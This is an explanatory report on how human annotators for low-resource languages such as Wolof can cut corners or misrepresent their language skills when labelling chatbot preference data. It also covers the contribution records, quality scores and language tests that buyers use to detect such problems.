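# Annotator shortcuts and fraud in small language-specific labelling pools

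## How preference labels are collected when a language has few annotators

AI developers train chatbots using preference labels, which people called annotators make by reading two answers to the same request and marking the better one. A developer can draw on thousands of annotators for English, but may find only a dozen, or one, for a low-resource language, which has little digital text and few language tools however many people speak it. Often nobody at the company buying the labels can read the language. An annotator can then take a shortcut, such as letting a chatbot choose, or commit fraud by lying about who they are or what languages they speak, and the buyer may never find out. Nobody appears to have published a measurement of how often this happens in preference data for small languages, so the evidence comes from related work on larger languages, volunteer projects, translation jobs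 and English-language crowdsourcing.

### From two answers to a trained chatbot

The work starts with a prompt, the request that a user types. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes the rest in unusual detail. The NVIDIA team took prompts from public collections of real chatbot conversations and had two different models answer each one. Annotators compared the answers on a six-point scale, from the first being much better to the second being much better, or marked neither as valid. They also wrote a sentence or two explaining why.

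Developers ask annotators to compare answers because judging is far easier than writing, as Lambert argues in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Many people can tell which of two explanations is clearer without being able to write either. The preferred answer may still be poor if the other is worse. Before training, developers also usually reduce graded preferences to one chosen answer and one rejected answer, which discards most of the detail.

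*Rejected Dialects* (2025) describes two common ways to use these pairs. In the older one, the developer trains a reward model, a separate program that scores an answer to a prompt, until chosen answers tend to score higher than rejected ones (the Bradley-Terry formula links the scores to the choices). The developer then trains the chatbot to write answers that score well. The newer method, direct preference optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and adjusts the chatbot itself to make the chosen answers more likely and the rejected ones less likely. In their basic form, both methods treat careless and careful labels the same way.

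### Who stands between the developer and the annotator

Developers rarely hire annotators themselves. In *Big Tech sets unfair terms and conditions for AI data workers globally*, Silva counted at least 30 intermediaries that supply human data work to Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Some are outsourcing firms that employ or contract their workers. Others run crowdwork platforms, where many people pick up tasks online, one at a time. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) quotes a statement in which Anthropic says it relies on "data work platforms" to engage and manage the people who select preferred outputs.

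Annotators and developers have little direct knowledge of each other. Outlier, a platform owned by the labelling company Scale AI, gives its clients code names such as Cabbage Patch, according to AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Revolution Comes With the Exploitation of Gig Workers*, and most of its workers do not know whose model they are training. Developers rely on the labelling company to tell them who the annotators are and which languages they speak.

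For small languages, preference labelling often reaches no annotators at all. Wang and colleagues drew on more than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions, but their multilingual data covers 13 languages, all of them widely used. *AfriHate* (2025), which collected hate-speech labels for African languages, found no suitable annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk or Prolific, two of the best-known platforms, and had to recruit and train native speakers itself. Some developers use no preference labels in the target language. In *Wolof-Adapted Industry-Ready Open-Weight Language Models* (2026), Lecorvé, Charlet and colleagues built chatbots for Wolof, which has 23 million speakers, most of them in Senegal. They ran DPO on 233,804 preference pairs, about 98% of them in English and none in Wolof. To compare the finished models, they used twelve Wolof-speaking employees of their own company.

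### What the usual checks require

*Users as Annotators (2025)* lists the standard ways to control the quality of preference labels. Buyers measure how often annotators agree, mix in gold questions whose answers they already know, retrain people who do badly and throw out suspect data. All of these methods need people; Wang and colleagues, for example, required three to five annotators for every comparison, kept the three judgements that agreed best, and dropped the comparison if those three differed by more than two points. *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), which labels texts for conflicts with human values, used two native speakers per language and a third to settle disputes. It also included ten items whose answers were probably known in every batch of fifty.

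*Aya Dataset* (Singh, Vargus and colleagues, 2024) gathered prompts and answers written by volunteers in 65 languages. The median language had 15 annotators, but Sindhi had only one active annotator. The project relied on contributors rating each other's work in the same language, which is impossible with one contributor. Because the contributors were volunteers writing text, the project isn't evidence about dishonesty among paid annotators, but a paid project in Sindhi would also need to find a second reader. Second readers may be scarce even in English. *ResponseRank* (2025) started from a dataset with four judgements per comparison and kept one at random to imitate how developers typically collect such data.

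Reviewers who know the language are just as hard to find. *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* (2025) describes a team that entered a 2024 translation contest covering Aragonese, Asturian and Aranese. The team conceded that it could not verify its own system's grammar or meaning because none of its members spoke the languages. Gold questions present the same problem, since somebody has to write them and get the answers right. The *AfriHate* team appointed a native speaker as language lead for each language, which is probably the best available remedy, though it means trusting one person whose own work may go unchecked.

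The threat of dismissal is also weaker when annotators are hard to replace. *Annotating Compositionality Scores for Irish Noun Compounds is Hard Work* (2025) reports that most native speakers of Irish live in scattered rural areas and that few have the linguistic training its task needed. The project ended up with three annotators. A manager who suspects one of three annotators must weigh that suspicion against losing a third of the workforce with no ready replacement.

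### One Wolof comparison, six ways to falsify it

For example, a customer in Dakar might write in Wolof that she sent phone credit to the wrong number and wants it back. Answer A is long and complete, but its Wolof reads like a French form translated word for word. Answer B covers the same steps in fewer words and in ordinary Dakar Wolof. An honest annotator who speaks the language reads both and chooses B.

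Some annotators paste both answers into a translation tool and compare the English versions instead of the originals. If answer A's only flaw is clumsy wording, the translation can smooth it over and make A look more thorough than B, so the annotator wrongly chooses A. If the answers differ in their facts, the translation may well preserve that difference, and the label would then be right.

**Asking a chatbot to choose.** An annotator can copy a chatbot's choice between two responses, but the quality of the label then depends on the chatbot. On Lecorvé and colleagues' test of Wolof understanding, where random guessing scores zero, Gemini-2.5-pro scored 0.45 and Qwen3-14B scored 0.10 before any Wolof training. When Gemini-2.5-flash graded 450 Wolof responses, native speakers accepted 95% of its grades. This makes the shortcut tempting and sometimes accurate, although accepting a grade is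 a weaker test than grading the response independently. A chatbot can also be biased for reasons unrelated to Wolof. Wang and colleagues note that GPT-4 tends to favour its own answers and those of models trained to respond similarly, so it may choose one of those answers even when the other response is better.

When a Wolof labelling job includes writing, such as composing a customer's question, an annotator can write the question in French and submit a machine translation as her own Wolof. The comparison then uses a question that no customer in Dakar would have phrased that way. Translation tools are good enough to make this attractive. Two native speakers who rated 50 sentences from Google Translate for Lecorvé and colleagues gave the Wolof an average of 4.78 out of 5 for linguistic quality.

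An annotator who clicks at random, without reading either answer, picks B half the time by luck. With enough labels, these random errors partly cancel out, whereas an annotator who judges translations will consistently favour stilted answers like A.

**Renting an account** happens when, for example, a Wolof speaker passes the entry test and then lets someone else work under their name for a share of the pay. The profile still describes a native speaker, but the labels come from someone who may be competent or may know no Wolof, and who may also take any of the other shortcuts.

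Annotators may overstate their language skill. Someone who grew up speaking French and picked up some Wolof at the market might register as a native speaker. She reads response A easily because it follows French, stumbles over the idiom in response B, and chooses A in good faith, without using any forbidden tool. Platforms often make it easy to claim a language. Contributors to the Aya project, for example, simply selected their languages when they signed up. Pay can be a motive. The news agency AFP (2025) found Outlier listing work for experts in biology, Malay and coding in Spanish at $30 to $50 an hour.

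Two honest practices resemble these shortcuts. One is post-editing, the correction of machine-translated text by hand. Singh and colleagues invited contributors to improve about a million machine-translated examples, and published the edited versions only if the edits came to at least five characters. A nearly untouched translation could pass, but everybody knew where the text came from. Presenting the same text as written from scratch would be a shortcut. The other practice is annotating in a second language, as the annotators in the Irish project did. The researchers published the annotators' language levels, which ranged from upper-intermediate to near-native, so readers can discount the labels accordingly.

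Annotators can also disagree for legitimate reasons. A fluent speaker might choose A, reasoning that a customer who has lost money wants every step spelled out. *Users as Annotators* points out that preference data often has no true answer to compare with. In a pool of fifty, an annotator who disagrees with the rest on nearly everything is worth checking, but when there are only two annotators, a disagreement doesn't show which of them is the outlier.

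### What each route leaves behind

| Route | Possible trace in the choices | Possible trace elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Judging a translation | Good on facts, poor on tone and idiom | Text copied out of the task window |
| Asking a chatbot | Close match with that chatbot's choices, and with other annotators who use it | Written reasons in a chatbot's style |
| Machine-translated writing | None | Translationese (stiff, source-like wording), or a near copy of a public tool's output |
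| Random clicking | Agreement near chance, failed gold questions | Very short working times, empty or repeated reasons |
| Renting an account | Sudden change in accuracy or habits | New devices, places or working hours |
| Overstating skill | Errors wherever idiom decides | Mistakes in a live conversation or writing test |

Each of these signs also has an innocent explanation. Fast readers finish early, people travel, and a careful annotator's labels will often match a good chatbot's because both picked the better answer.

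A preference label is a single letter, A or B, so one label tells an investigator almost nothing about whether the annotator chose it honestly or copied it. Most tools for catching AI use look for statistical patterns in wording. Zhang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth*, observe that such tools suit essays and summaries but not multiple-choice labels, which contain no wording to analyse, and they name preference labelling among the tasks where this matters most. Investigators are left with patterns across hundreds of labels, and several of the patterns in the table appear only when other annotators have judged the same items.

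A written reason for each preference is limited evidence that the annotator can read the language. Wang and colleagues asked for 10 to 50 English words, apparently for the multilingual comparisons as well. An annotator who can't read Wolof could still write an English sentence about a Wolof answer, or have a chatbot write it. A reason in Wolof would be better evidence, but the buyer would need a Wolof reader to assess it.

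### Why workers cut corners and companies let them

Per-task pay always rewards speed, and a quota of tasks per shift does too. For a hypothetical task that pays a flat $3, an annotator who reads both answers closely and finishes in twelve minutes earns $15 an hour, the starting wage that one British Outlier worker described to AlgorithmWatch. An annotator who pastes everything into a chatbot and finishes in three minutes earns $60 an hour.

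Time limits add to the pressure. AlgorithmWatch interviewed more than 50 people who worked for Outlier and its competitors. Outlier workers described an on-screen timer and said their rate dropped once the allotted time ran out. Some projects paid nothing for a task still unfinished after that. Training was mostly unpaid, and new tasks could appear at one in the morning and be gone by breakfast. In a survey of US data workers published by the union CWA, more than half of those who worked to an estimated task time said it was often too short to do the task accurately, and 87% said they regularly received tasks without adequate training.

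These accounts concern pay and conditions, and none of the workers in them admits to cheating. They also come mostly from workers in bigger languages. A Wolof specialist may earn a better rate and have more to lose. Platforms can also punish workers harshly. One worker in India, who compared answers from two AI models, told AlgorithmWatch that Outlier suspended their account for an unspecified breach of policy and never paid the $20 to $30 owed. The threat of suspension deters shortcuts only if the platform can tell who took them, which it can't do in a small language.

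Labelling companies have their own reasons not to investigate annotators closely. Lambert says a small contract for preference data costs around $500,000 and runs for six weeks, with a batch due every week. Vendors are often already short of qualified people. Some also depend heavily on one customer. Silva found that single clients accounted for 14% to 48% of a vendor's revenue, and such clients can press for lower prices or take the work elsewhere. A project manager with only three Wolof speakers and a batch due that week therefore has little incentive to investigate one of them.

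A buyer might still detect bad labels after delivery by checking whether the model trained on them improves. Teams expect to discard much of the early data and hope to see improvement by the fourth or fifth week. For Wolof, however, a chatbot may well judge that improvement. Lecorvé and colleagues used Gemini-2.5-flash to score free-form Wolof answers, and added human comparisons because they did not want to rely on it alone. If annotators secretly copied their choices from the chatbot that judges the model, the model would tend to score well, and the buyer would mistake bad labels for good ones.

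## Contribution records: how few people produce a small-language dataset

Most collection platforms log which account supplied each item. A buyer can use these contribution records to see how much of a dataset came from one person, but not how an annotator arrived at a label. The Aya Dataset has some of the most detailed published records for small languages, though its volunteers wrote prompts and answers instead of comparing them. A preference project in the same languages would have to recruit from the same speakers, although pay might bring in more of them.

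### Who wrote the Aya Dataset

Singh and colleagues released 204,114 items in 65 languages. Nearly 3,000 people registered, but they were distributed very unevenly across languages. English had 130 annotators, 95 of whom were working in a second language, while the median per language was 15. Malagasy had 14,597 items and Kurdish had 79.

In many languages, a few people did most of the work. Zulu and Sindhi each had a single volunteer who did all the writing and editing. In 12 languages, five or fewer people supplied every item. The project set no quotas, and many volunteers stopped after one or two contributions. Burmese began with 35 motivated volunteers, but they withdrew when civil war broke out.

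With so few people, one contributor's misunderstanding can affect many entries. A contributor working in English, Somali and Standard Arabic made 3,684 submissions in the wrong format, more than 46 times the number in the whole Kurdish collection. Each submission should have paired a request with a reply, but the contributor pasted part of a text as the request and the next part as the reply, with no instruction to continue it. Singh and colleagues attribute this to inexperience with AI, and adding a line such as "complete this extract" would have fixed it.

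### Points, and a score that needs other people

Aya gave two points for an original prompt and answer. Working on an existing item earned up to three: one for rating it, one for editing the prompt and one for editing the answer. Public leaderboards ranked contributors by day, by week and overall, and people who reached 500, 1,000 or 5,000 contributions received certificates and project clothing. All of this rewards volume, so halfway through the organisers added a score that also depended on quality:

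Score = max(0, Q − 3) × E + (T₊ ÷ T) × C

E is the number of existing items the annotator edited. Q is the average rating that other annotators gave those edits, from 1 (much worse than before) to 5 (much better), with 3 meaning no noticeable difference. C is the number of original items the annotator wrote. T is the number of those originals that others reviewed, and T₊ is the number they approved. An annotator who made 200 edits with an average rating of 4, and wrote 300 originals of which reviewers approved 90%, would score 1 × 200 + 0.9 × 300, or 470. Edits that average 3 or less add nothing to the score.

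Submissions became longer and more numerous after the score appeared. The guidelines asked for full answers, so longer submissions were partly intended, but the correlation between length and approval was only 0.27.

With a single annotator, as in Sindhi, Q has no value and T is zero, so the formula divides zero by zero. A second annotator would make the score computable but not very trustworthy, because each person's score would depend entirely on the other, who might approve everything out of friendship or reject everything out of rivalry.

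### Forty million speakers, 66 contributors

A language with many speakers can still have few people willing to write it. Tamazight, also known as Berber, has more than 40 million speakers across North Africa and the diaspora. Awal, a platform that three organisations in Catalonia launched in 2024, collects translations between Tamazight and other languages. Öktem and Boudichat (2025) report in *Awal* that 66 of the platform's 286 registered users had contributed translations by 13 June 2025, producing 6,421 translation pairs. A single launch weekend had brought in more than 3,500 sentences, equal to more than half that total.

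Many fluent speakers had never learned the Tifinagh script, and people who wrote Tamazight in Latin letters to their families told the organisers that they "don't write correctly". Preference labelling requires more reading than writing, so it might exclude fewer people, but the same speakers also doubted their reading ability.

Even with 66 contributors, checking lagged behind writing, and only 34% of pairs had the two approvals they needed from other users. Awal openly allowed post-editing and offered a button that filled in a machine translation for the user to correct. It also awarded points for every character in the text boxes. Depending on how the platform counts characters, a user who changed two words of a long machine translation could earn about as much as one who wrote the whole translation.

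### The effective number of annotators

A plain headcount treats someone who wrote two sentences the same as someone who wrote two thousand. The effective number of annotators corrects for this. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the shares of the dataset that each person contributed, then

N = 1 ÷ (p₁² + p₂² + … )

Five people who contribute 20% each have an effective number of 5. If their shares are instead 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent, the squares are 0.36, 0.04, 0.01, 0.0025 and 0.0025. These add up to 0.415, so the effective number N is 1/0.415, or about 2.4. The sum also gives the chance, 41.5%, that the same person produced two items picked at random from a large dataset with these shares.

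Squaring the shares also matches how annotators' personal habits add up across a dataset. A model can learn these habits, such as a taste for long answers, along with the task. If a habit varies independently from person to person with variance σ², the dataset's average leaning has variance σ² ÷ N. The typical size of that leaning is 45% of one person's with five equal contributors, but 64% with the uneven five.

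The largest contributor's share limits N. If one person has done 60% of the work, N cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.36, or about 2.8, however many others contribute. With a hundred others splitting the remaining 40% equally, N would be 2.77. For the 12 Aya languages in which five people wrote everything, N is at most 5, and for Zulu and Sindhi it is 1.

### Preference data that can be traced to individuals

Computing N requires every item to carry an identifier for its annotator, such as a random code. In OpenAssistant, a volunteer project, participants wrote both sides of chatbot conversations and ranked the replies. *OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and that a few "power users" contributed a significant proportion, but it does not give the number of contributors for each language.

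The OpenAssistant data card lists a user code and a language for every message, so anyone can count the writers in each language. It also gives the number of messages per language: 71,956 in English, 947 in Basque, 66 in Greek and 19 in Slovak. At most 19 people wrote the Slovak messages, and possibly only one did. The rankings of replies are the part of the dataset closest to preference labelling, but the published fields do not identify who made them. The project asked for three rankings of each set of replies and merged them into one order, and the card lists only the merged rank.

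Newer preference datasets are better at separating choices by annotator, though mostly in large languages. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) introduces Community Alignment, which keeps each annotator's choices separate. Two-thirds of its comparisons are in languages other than English, including Hindi, Italian and Portuguese. The paper also compares the dataset with PRISM, a preference dataset that separates annotators too, and with HH, Anthropic's English data on helpful and harmless answers, which does not.

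The best contribution record for a small language comes from Basque. In *Instructing Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages*, Sainz, Perez and colleagues (2025) invited any Basque speaker to compare chatbot answers online and collected 12,890 preferences in 14 days. They used the preferences to rank models and released the data partly so that others could train on it.

| Preference dataset | Comparisons | Annotators | Average per annotator |
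|---|---|---|---|
| HH (English) | 169,352 | 115 | 1,473 |
| PRISM (99% English) | 27,172 | 1,500 | 18 |
| Community Alignment (five languages) | 233,319 | 3,603 | 65 |
| Basque arena | 12,890 | about 1,680 | 8 |

In Community Alignment, the median annotator made 67 comparisons and the average was 65. If a few people had done most of the work, the average would be well above the median, so the work was probably divided fairly evenly among annotators across the whole dataset, though not necessarily within each language.

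A low-resource language can still have a large pool of annotators. Basque has about a thousandth of the presence of English in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages, yet a public campaign with prizes drew well over a thousand people. A different Basque project, *Multimodal Large Language Models for Low-Resource Languages* (2025), used four native speakers to rate answers to 199 prompts. *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments, used three annotators per language, even for languages as large as Spanish and Arabic. The paper lists annotators by code, which shows that one doctoral student covered both Dutch and English. Adding up separate headcounts for each language would have counted that student twice.

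Developers often publish less useful information. Wang and colleagues, for instance, report their annotators' countries, with 7.1% of the multilingual group in South Korea. Readers can't tell from this whether one person did half of the Korean comparisons.

### A large contribution is not evidence of cheating

The volunteer who wrote all the Zulu entries may have been the most conscientious person in the project, but contribution totals alone can't distinguish that volunteer from someone who pasted in chatbot answers all day. Timestamps help a little, because nobody can carefully compare two long answers every five seconds for eight hours. Beyond that, a buyer has to examine the work.

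Sainz and colleagues found dishonest users in the Basque arena, where some people rushed through comparisons to win prizes offered for activity. The team identified these users through heuristics and manual review, and banned them. This is direct evidence of people cutting corners in a small-language preference pool, under an incentive that resembles per-task pay. Kilcher and colleagues likewise banned users who pasted in ChatGPT's answers, which they caught partly by searching for phrases such as "as a large language model". That search wouldn't work on preference labels, which contain no such phrases.

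Records also count accounts, which may not match people. Some Aya contributors wrote with their grandparents, so one account could reflect the knowledge of several speakers. A dishonest worker could open five accounts and appear to be five annotators. If five real people all copy their choices from the same chatbot, the formula still gives an effective number of 5, because it assumes independent annotators. Shortcuts can break that assumption without changing the totals.

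Prolific annotators are useful because someone who has judged thousands of answers knows the guidelines, has settled on a way of handling awkward cases, and tends to apply the same standard from week to week. Fifty newcomers would each apply their own. Most of Awal's data came from linguists, researchers and activists, and Öktem and Boudichat recommend concentrating on these people while teaching others to write. That seems right for a language with few confident readers. But experience only helps if somebody corrects mistakes early, and the Aya contributor with 3,684 misformatted items had only practised doing the task incorrectly.

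### What a cap would cost

A buyer worried about depending on a few annotators can cap each person's contribution, but a strict cap requires many people. *PolyGuard* (2025), which describes a tool for detecting unsafe text, had annotators check 50 items in each of 16 languages, with three people per item and ten items per person. That is 150 judgements per language, or work for 15 people. The team recruited 191 people through Prolific, some of whom evidently did more than one batch. At the same rate, a modest preference dataset of 5,000 comparisons with three judgements each would need 1,500 annotators in one language. The *AfriHate* team, working in African languages, found no suitable annotators on Prolific.

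Capping each person's share is gentler. If nobody may supply more than 40% of a dataset, the effective number can't fall below 2.5, and a 20% cap guarantees at least 5. But applying a cap to a finished dataset means discarding labels. Take 1,000 labels split 60, 20, 10, 5 and 5 percent, as before. To meet a 40% cap, the buyer must cut the largest contributor from 600 labels to about 267, which shrinks the dataset by a third and raises the effective number from 2.4 to 3.5. To meet a 20% cap, all five people must contribute equally. Since the least active supplied only 50 labels, the buyer can keep only 50 from each person, or 250 in total.

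If one person's work is good, halving the dataset's dependence on them would rarely justify losing three-quarters of the data. A cap during collection avoids this loss only if other annotators have time to take over the tasks, and it may tempt a productive worker to continue under someone else's name. Zulu and Sindhi each had only one contributor in Aya, so any cap below 100% would have removed those languages from the dataset.

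Where there is only one regular annotator, the money is probably better spent on hiring an outside reader for a few days. If the reader checks 100 randomly chosen labels and finds none that are plainly wrong, the buyer can be about 95% confident that fewer than 3% of the whole set are plainly wrong. The reader must be able to judge the language, and can reject only choices that no competent speaker would defend, so an annotator who always leaned slightly towards stilted, translated-sounding answers could still pass.

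## Language tests: do annotators speak the languages they claim?

A contribution record can show that one account supplied every Zulu item, but not whether the person behind the account speaks Zulu. Finding that out requires a test, which research papers seldom describe. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language technology. The papers reported a recruitment method for 90.4% of the tasks, but the annotators' command of the language for only 24.0%. Some researchers probably checked it without saying so.

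Many buyers rely on annotators' own claims about which languages they speak. *PolyGuard* chose its Prolific workers by the languages listed in their profiles and by their approval rate. The approval rate shows only that earlier clients accepted their work, which may have been in another language.

### Ten words for fifteen cents

The largest test of annotators' language claims dates from 2014. For *The Language Demographics of Amazon Mechanical Turk*, Pavlick, Post and colleagues posted paid translation tasks in 100 languages on Amazon's crowdwork platform, and 5,281 workers took part over three and a half months.

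For each language, the team collected the 10,000 most frequent words in popular Wikipedia articles. Each task paid workers 15 cents to translate ten of these words, shown in example sentences, into English. Workers also stated their native language and country, and the team looked up the location of their IP addresses.

Two of the ten words were gold questions. The team took the answers from the titles of Wikipedia articles on the same subject in English and the other language. A translation counted as correct if it matched the English title or if other workers judged it a synonym. Each worker's score was the average share of gold words they got right. The team averaged these scores across workers so that a few prolific people couldn't dominate a language's score.

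Gold questions catch people who type nonsense, but people can pass them by looking up all ten words in Google Translate, which usually translates the gold words correctly. The team displayed the words as images to prevent people from pasting them into Google Translate, but anyone who could type the script could retype them.

To find the copiers, Pavlick and colleagues ran the word lists through Google Translate for the 51 foreign languages it then covered, and counted how often each worker's answers matched Google's exactly. Honest workers will often match too, since many words have one obvious translation. The team removed the 500 workers with the highest overlap, all above 70%, and kept about 90% of the translations. Nobody confirmed that those 500 people had cheated, so the number depends on the team's cutoff and isn't a measured rate of fraud. FLORES-101, a translation benchmark, later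 used a similar copy check on professional translators.

### Irish speakers in India

The scores below cover only workers who remained after that cut. "In region" means in a country where people plausibly speak the language, according to Ethnologue, a catalogue of the world's languages. For all five languages, those countries included the United States.

| Language | Score in region (workers) | Score out of region (workers) | Out-of-region workers in India |
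|---|---|---|---|
| Irish | 0.74 (54) | 0.71 (47) | 36 |
| Swedish | 0.73 (54) | 0.71 (45) | 23 |
| Amharic | 0.14 (16) | 0.01 (99) | 70 |
| Breton | 0.17 (3) | 0.18 (89) | 83 |
| Russian | 0.15 (67) | 0.12 (27) | 14 |

Pavlick and colleagues call it implausible that 36 people in India knew Irish about as well as workers in Ireland and the United States, and they attribute the result to online translation that their filter had missed. A worker who copied two-thirds of the words and guessed the rest would have stayed under the filter's 70% limit.

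The 99 out-of-region Amharic workers got almost every gold word wrong. The paper doesn't list the languages that Google covered, but Google Translate added Amharic only in 2016, so these workers had no such tool to copy from. Workers who falsely claimed to speak Irish could copy translations and appear competent. As translation tools cover more languages, obvious failures like the Amharic ones will become rarer, even if workers are no more honest.

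Amharic also has its own script, which a worker who couldn't read it would have struggled to retype. Breton helps to separate the two explanations because it uses the Latin alphabet but wasn't covered by Google Translate until 2024. The 89 out-of-region workers scored only 0.18 in Breton, which suggests the missing translator mattered more than the script. But there were only three in-region workers, all in the United States, so we can't tell from the study what a fluent Breton speaker would have scored.

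The 67 in-region workers for Russian, six of them in Russia itself, averaged 0.15. It seems more likely that something was wrong with the Russian gold words or the way the task displayed them than that nearly all of these workers were lying. The low in-region score for Amharic may have a similar cause. A broken test is harder to catch in Amharic because fewer people read it, and a buyer with no Amharic reader might reject honest applicants for failing one.

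Pavlick and colleagues recommend accepting workers only from countries where people speak the language. That rule would have excluded the workers in India who accepted Irish tasks but kept the 62 there who accepted French ones, because India counted as a place where people plausibly speak French. It would also have excluded emigrants. Hindi workers outside the region, in places such as the United Arab Emirates and Britain, scored 0.69 against 0.63 for those inside it, though there were only seven of them. The rule would have excluded every Wolof worker, since the team lists Wolof among the languages with no active in-region workers. More than 75 workers outside the region accepted Wolof tasks, at least 70% of them in India. IP addresses can also mislead, since proxy services can make a connection appear to come from another country.

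### A harder test in 2022

In *Beyond Counting Datasets*, Yu, Asai and colleagues (2022) ran a small pilot on the same platform in English and five other widely used languages. Workers judged whether product reviews were positive or negative, and the team checked their answers against the customers' star ratings. In the five other languages, workers also had to translate a sentence into the language without translation tools. The team chose a sentence that tools often got wrong. It described Washington, D.C. as "formally" the District of Columbia, which Google's German translation rendered as "formerly".

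All workers had to be in suitable countries and have approval rates of at least 95%, but 33% still copied their translation from a tool. The team then repeated the task in four languages, admitting only workers with a language qualification from Amazon.

| Language | Reviews judged correctly, no qualification | Reviews judged correctly, with qualification | Labels collected with qualification (target 200) |
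|---|---|---|---|
| English | 77% | not tested | – |
| Spanish | 51.5% | 95% | 140 |
| German | 48.5% | 95% | 40 |
| French | 57% | 100% | 60 |
| Chinese | 53.5% | 80% | 30 |
| Japanese | 65.5% | none available | – |

Guessing would give 50%, so most of the unqualified groups were barely better than chance. Eight years earlier, Pavlick and colleagues had recommended Spanish, German and French for crowdsourcing on this platform. With so few workers, the exact percentages don't mean much, but the improvement is too large to dismiss. The qualification also cut copying to 7%, but it cost an extra dollar per assignment, and most of the labels never came despite a four-day wait. Amazon offered it for only five languages, none of them low-resource.

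Yu and colleagues also used the translated sentence as a filter. They kept a submission only if the translation didn't match a tool's and a native speaker judged it at least partly correct. Accuracy on the reviews rose from 63.5% to 81.0%. This is evidence that a language test can predict the quality of a different labelling task, though someone who knew the language still had to mark the test.

A strict test also needs enough applicants. Yu and colleagues reported the number of Prolific workers by first language as of January 2022, counting only those active in the previous 90 days. English had 93,056, Spanish 9,060, Welsh 89, Basque 27 and Amharic 25, while Somali and Burmese had fewer than 25 each. These counts cover one platform, and the Basque arena later drew far more people than Prolific had. But the platforms still haven't solved the problem. *WorldSpeech* (2026), a collection of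 recorded speech, sought two native or fluent raters for each language but found none on Prolific for its lowest-resource languages, so it had to rely on automatic checks for those.

### The Milimili exam

*Milimili. Collecting Parallel Data via Crowdsourcing* (Antonov, 2023) describes a project that paid people on the crowdwork platform Toloka to translate between Chechen and Russian, and between English and Fula, a West African language. Translators only had to declare that they knew both languages, but the people who checked their work had to take an entrance exam.

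Candidates judged ten translations. Five were correct, two were translations of other sentences, one was in the wrong language, and two were word-for-word versions assembled from an online dictionary. Antonov calls the exam fairly easy. A candidate could score eight out of ten by spotting the three crude errors, perhaps from mismatched names and numbers, and approving everything else. Only the two word-for-word translations tested whether the candidate knew how a natural sentence should read, which preference annotators have to judge.

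Too few people passed even this exam to check all 220 translations from Fula into English, so the project checked 88 and kept 53. It checked all 1,096 translations between Chechen and Russian. Some of the Fula candidates who failed may have been fluent, because Fula has several dialects that differ significantly. Antonov aimed for the Nigerian variety but didn't strictly enforce it, and a speaker from Senegal could reasonably mark an unfamiliar Nigerian sentence as wrong.

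Antonov advises against the method for languages that machine translation already covers, because workers started using it.

### When a chatbot can sit the exam

An applicant can now use a chatbot to pass many written language tests. Lothritz and Cabot (2025), in *Testing Low-Resource Language Support in LLMs Using Language Proficiency Exams*, gave 45 language models the official exams in Luxembourgish, which has nearly 600,000 speakers. The exams run from A1, for beginners, to C2, for the most proficient. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 92.3% at A1 and 77.1% at C1. DeepSeek-R1 scored 82.5% at C2, and stronger models have since replaced both.

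Lothritz and Cabot made the exams somewhat easier by turning open questions into multiple choice and giving the models transcripts instead of recordings. Luxembourgish is also close to German, which gave the models an advantage they wouldn't have in Wolof. They did worse on idioms and on words unique to Luxembourgish, which suggests that tests should concentrate on those, though newer models may now handle them better. Passing an unsupervised written test now shows only that the applicant, or some person or tool helping them, could answer the questions.

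A supervised exam with an identity check would still be good evidence of skill. But *A Gamified Evaluation and Recruitment Platform for Low Resource Language Machine Translation* notes that standard certificates exist for languages such as Japanese, Korean and English but not for most low-resource languages.

### Interviews, dialects and referrals

A live conversation is harder to fake. *MENLO* (Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues, 2025) describes the most thorough checks found for multilingual preference data. The team at Meta collected comparisons of chatbot answers in 47 language varieties, most of them widely used. An outside vendor verified its annotators' identities and locations and required each to pass the vendor's fluency certification. Meta also hired expert annotators, who each had a 30-minute language interview with a specialist, and compared their labels with the vendor's.

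Both groups then took practice tests on the labelling guidelines, with a pass mark of 80%. The tests used English examples, so they tested people's understanding of the rules but not their Czech or Hebrew. The team therefore relied on the certification and the interviews to check language skill. It hired experts in only 43 of the 47 varieties, so for the other four it relied on the certification alone.

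Nobody appears to have published how often such interviews reject genuine speakers or admit false ones. The nearest evidence comes from asylum cases, where governments use speech to test claims about where people come from. Quartz's *After braving death to reach Europe, this is the final test refugees* describes one company's method. A native speaker talks to the applicant for about 20 minutes and listens for dialect features, and an analyst then reports on the person's sounds, grammar and vocabulary. The Dutch immigration service (IND) says in *CELIA* that human analysis requires native or near-native command of the language, linguistic expertise and forensic training. Few labelling companies could find a Wolof speaker who meets all three requirements.

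Even specialists make mistakes with people whose speech is mixed. Matras, a linguist who has studied these tests in Arabic and Kurdish, reports (2021) concerns that analysts are underqualified and fail to allow for variation in speech. Someone who has moved between regions, or grew up abroad with parents from two towns, may not sound like a speaker from any one place.

Automated language tests also make mistakes. Verfassungsblog (2026) explains that German officials use a program to guess asylum applicants' dialects when their documents are missing or suspect. According to the Sussex Centre for Migration Research, the German government reported that the program recognised Arabic dialects correctly 80% of the time in 2017 and 87% in 2023. A test with 87% accuracy would misclassify about 13 of every 100 genuine speakers. In AlgorithmWatch's *The BAMF's controversial dialect recognition software*,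 a computational linguist from the centre that supplies the program's training data calls the approach "pretty much hopeless". The program also covers only a few large languages, which EuroMeSCo (2025) lists as Dari, Farsi, Pashto and five groups of Arabic dialects.

A buyer of labels needs to know whether someone can read and judge a text, whereas asylum officials want to know where someone comes from. A woman raised in Marseille by Senegalese parents might fail a test of Dakar dialect but still see immediately that an answer uses Wolof words with French phrasing. Or she might speak Wolof perfectly at home but never have read it. Questions about local slang or landmarks would not reveal either of these things, and their answers are easy to look up.

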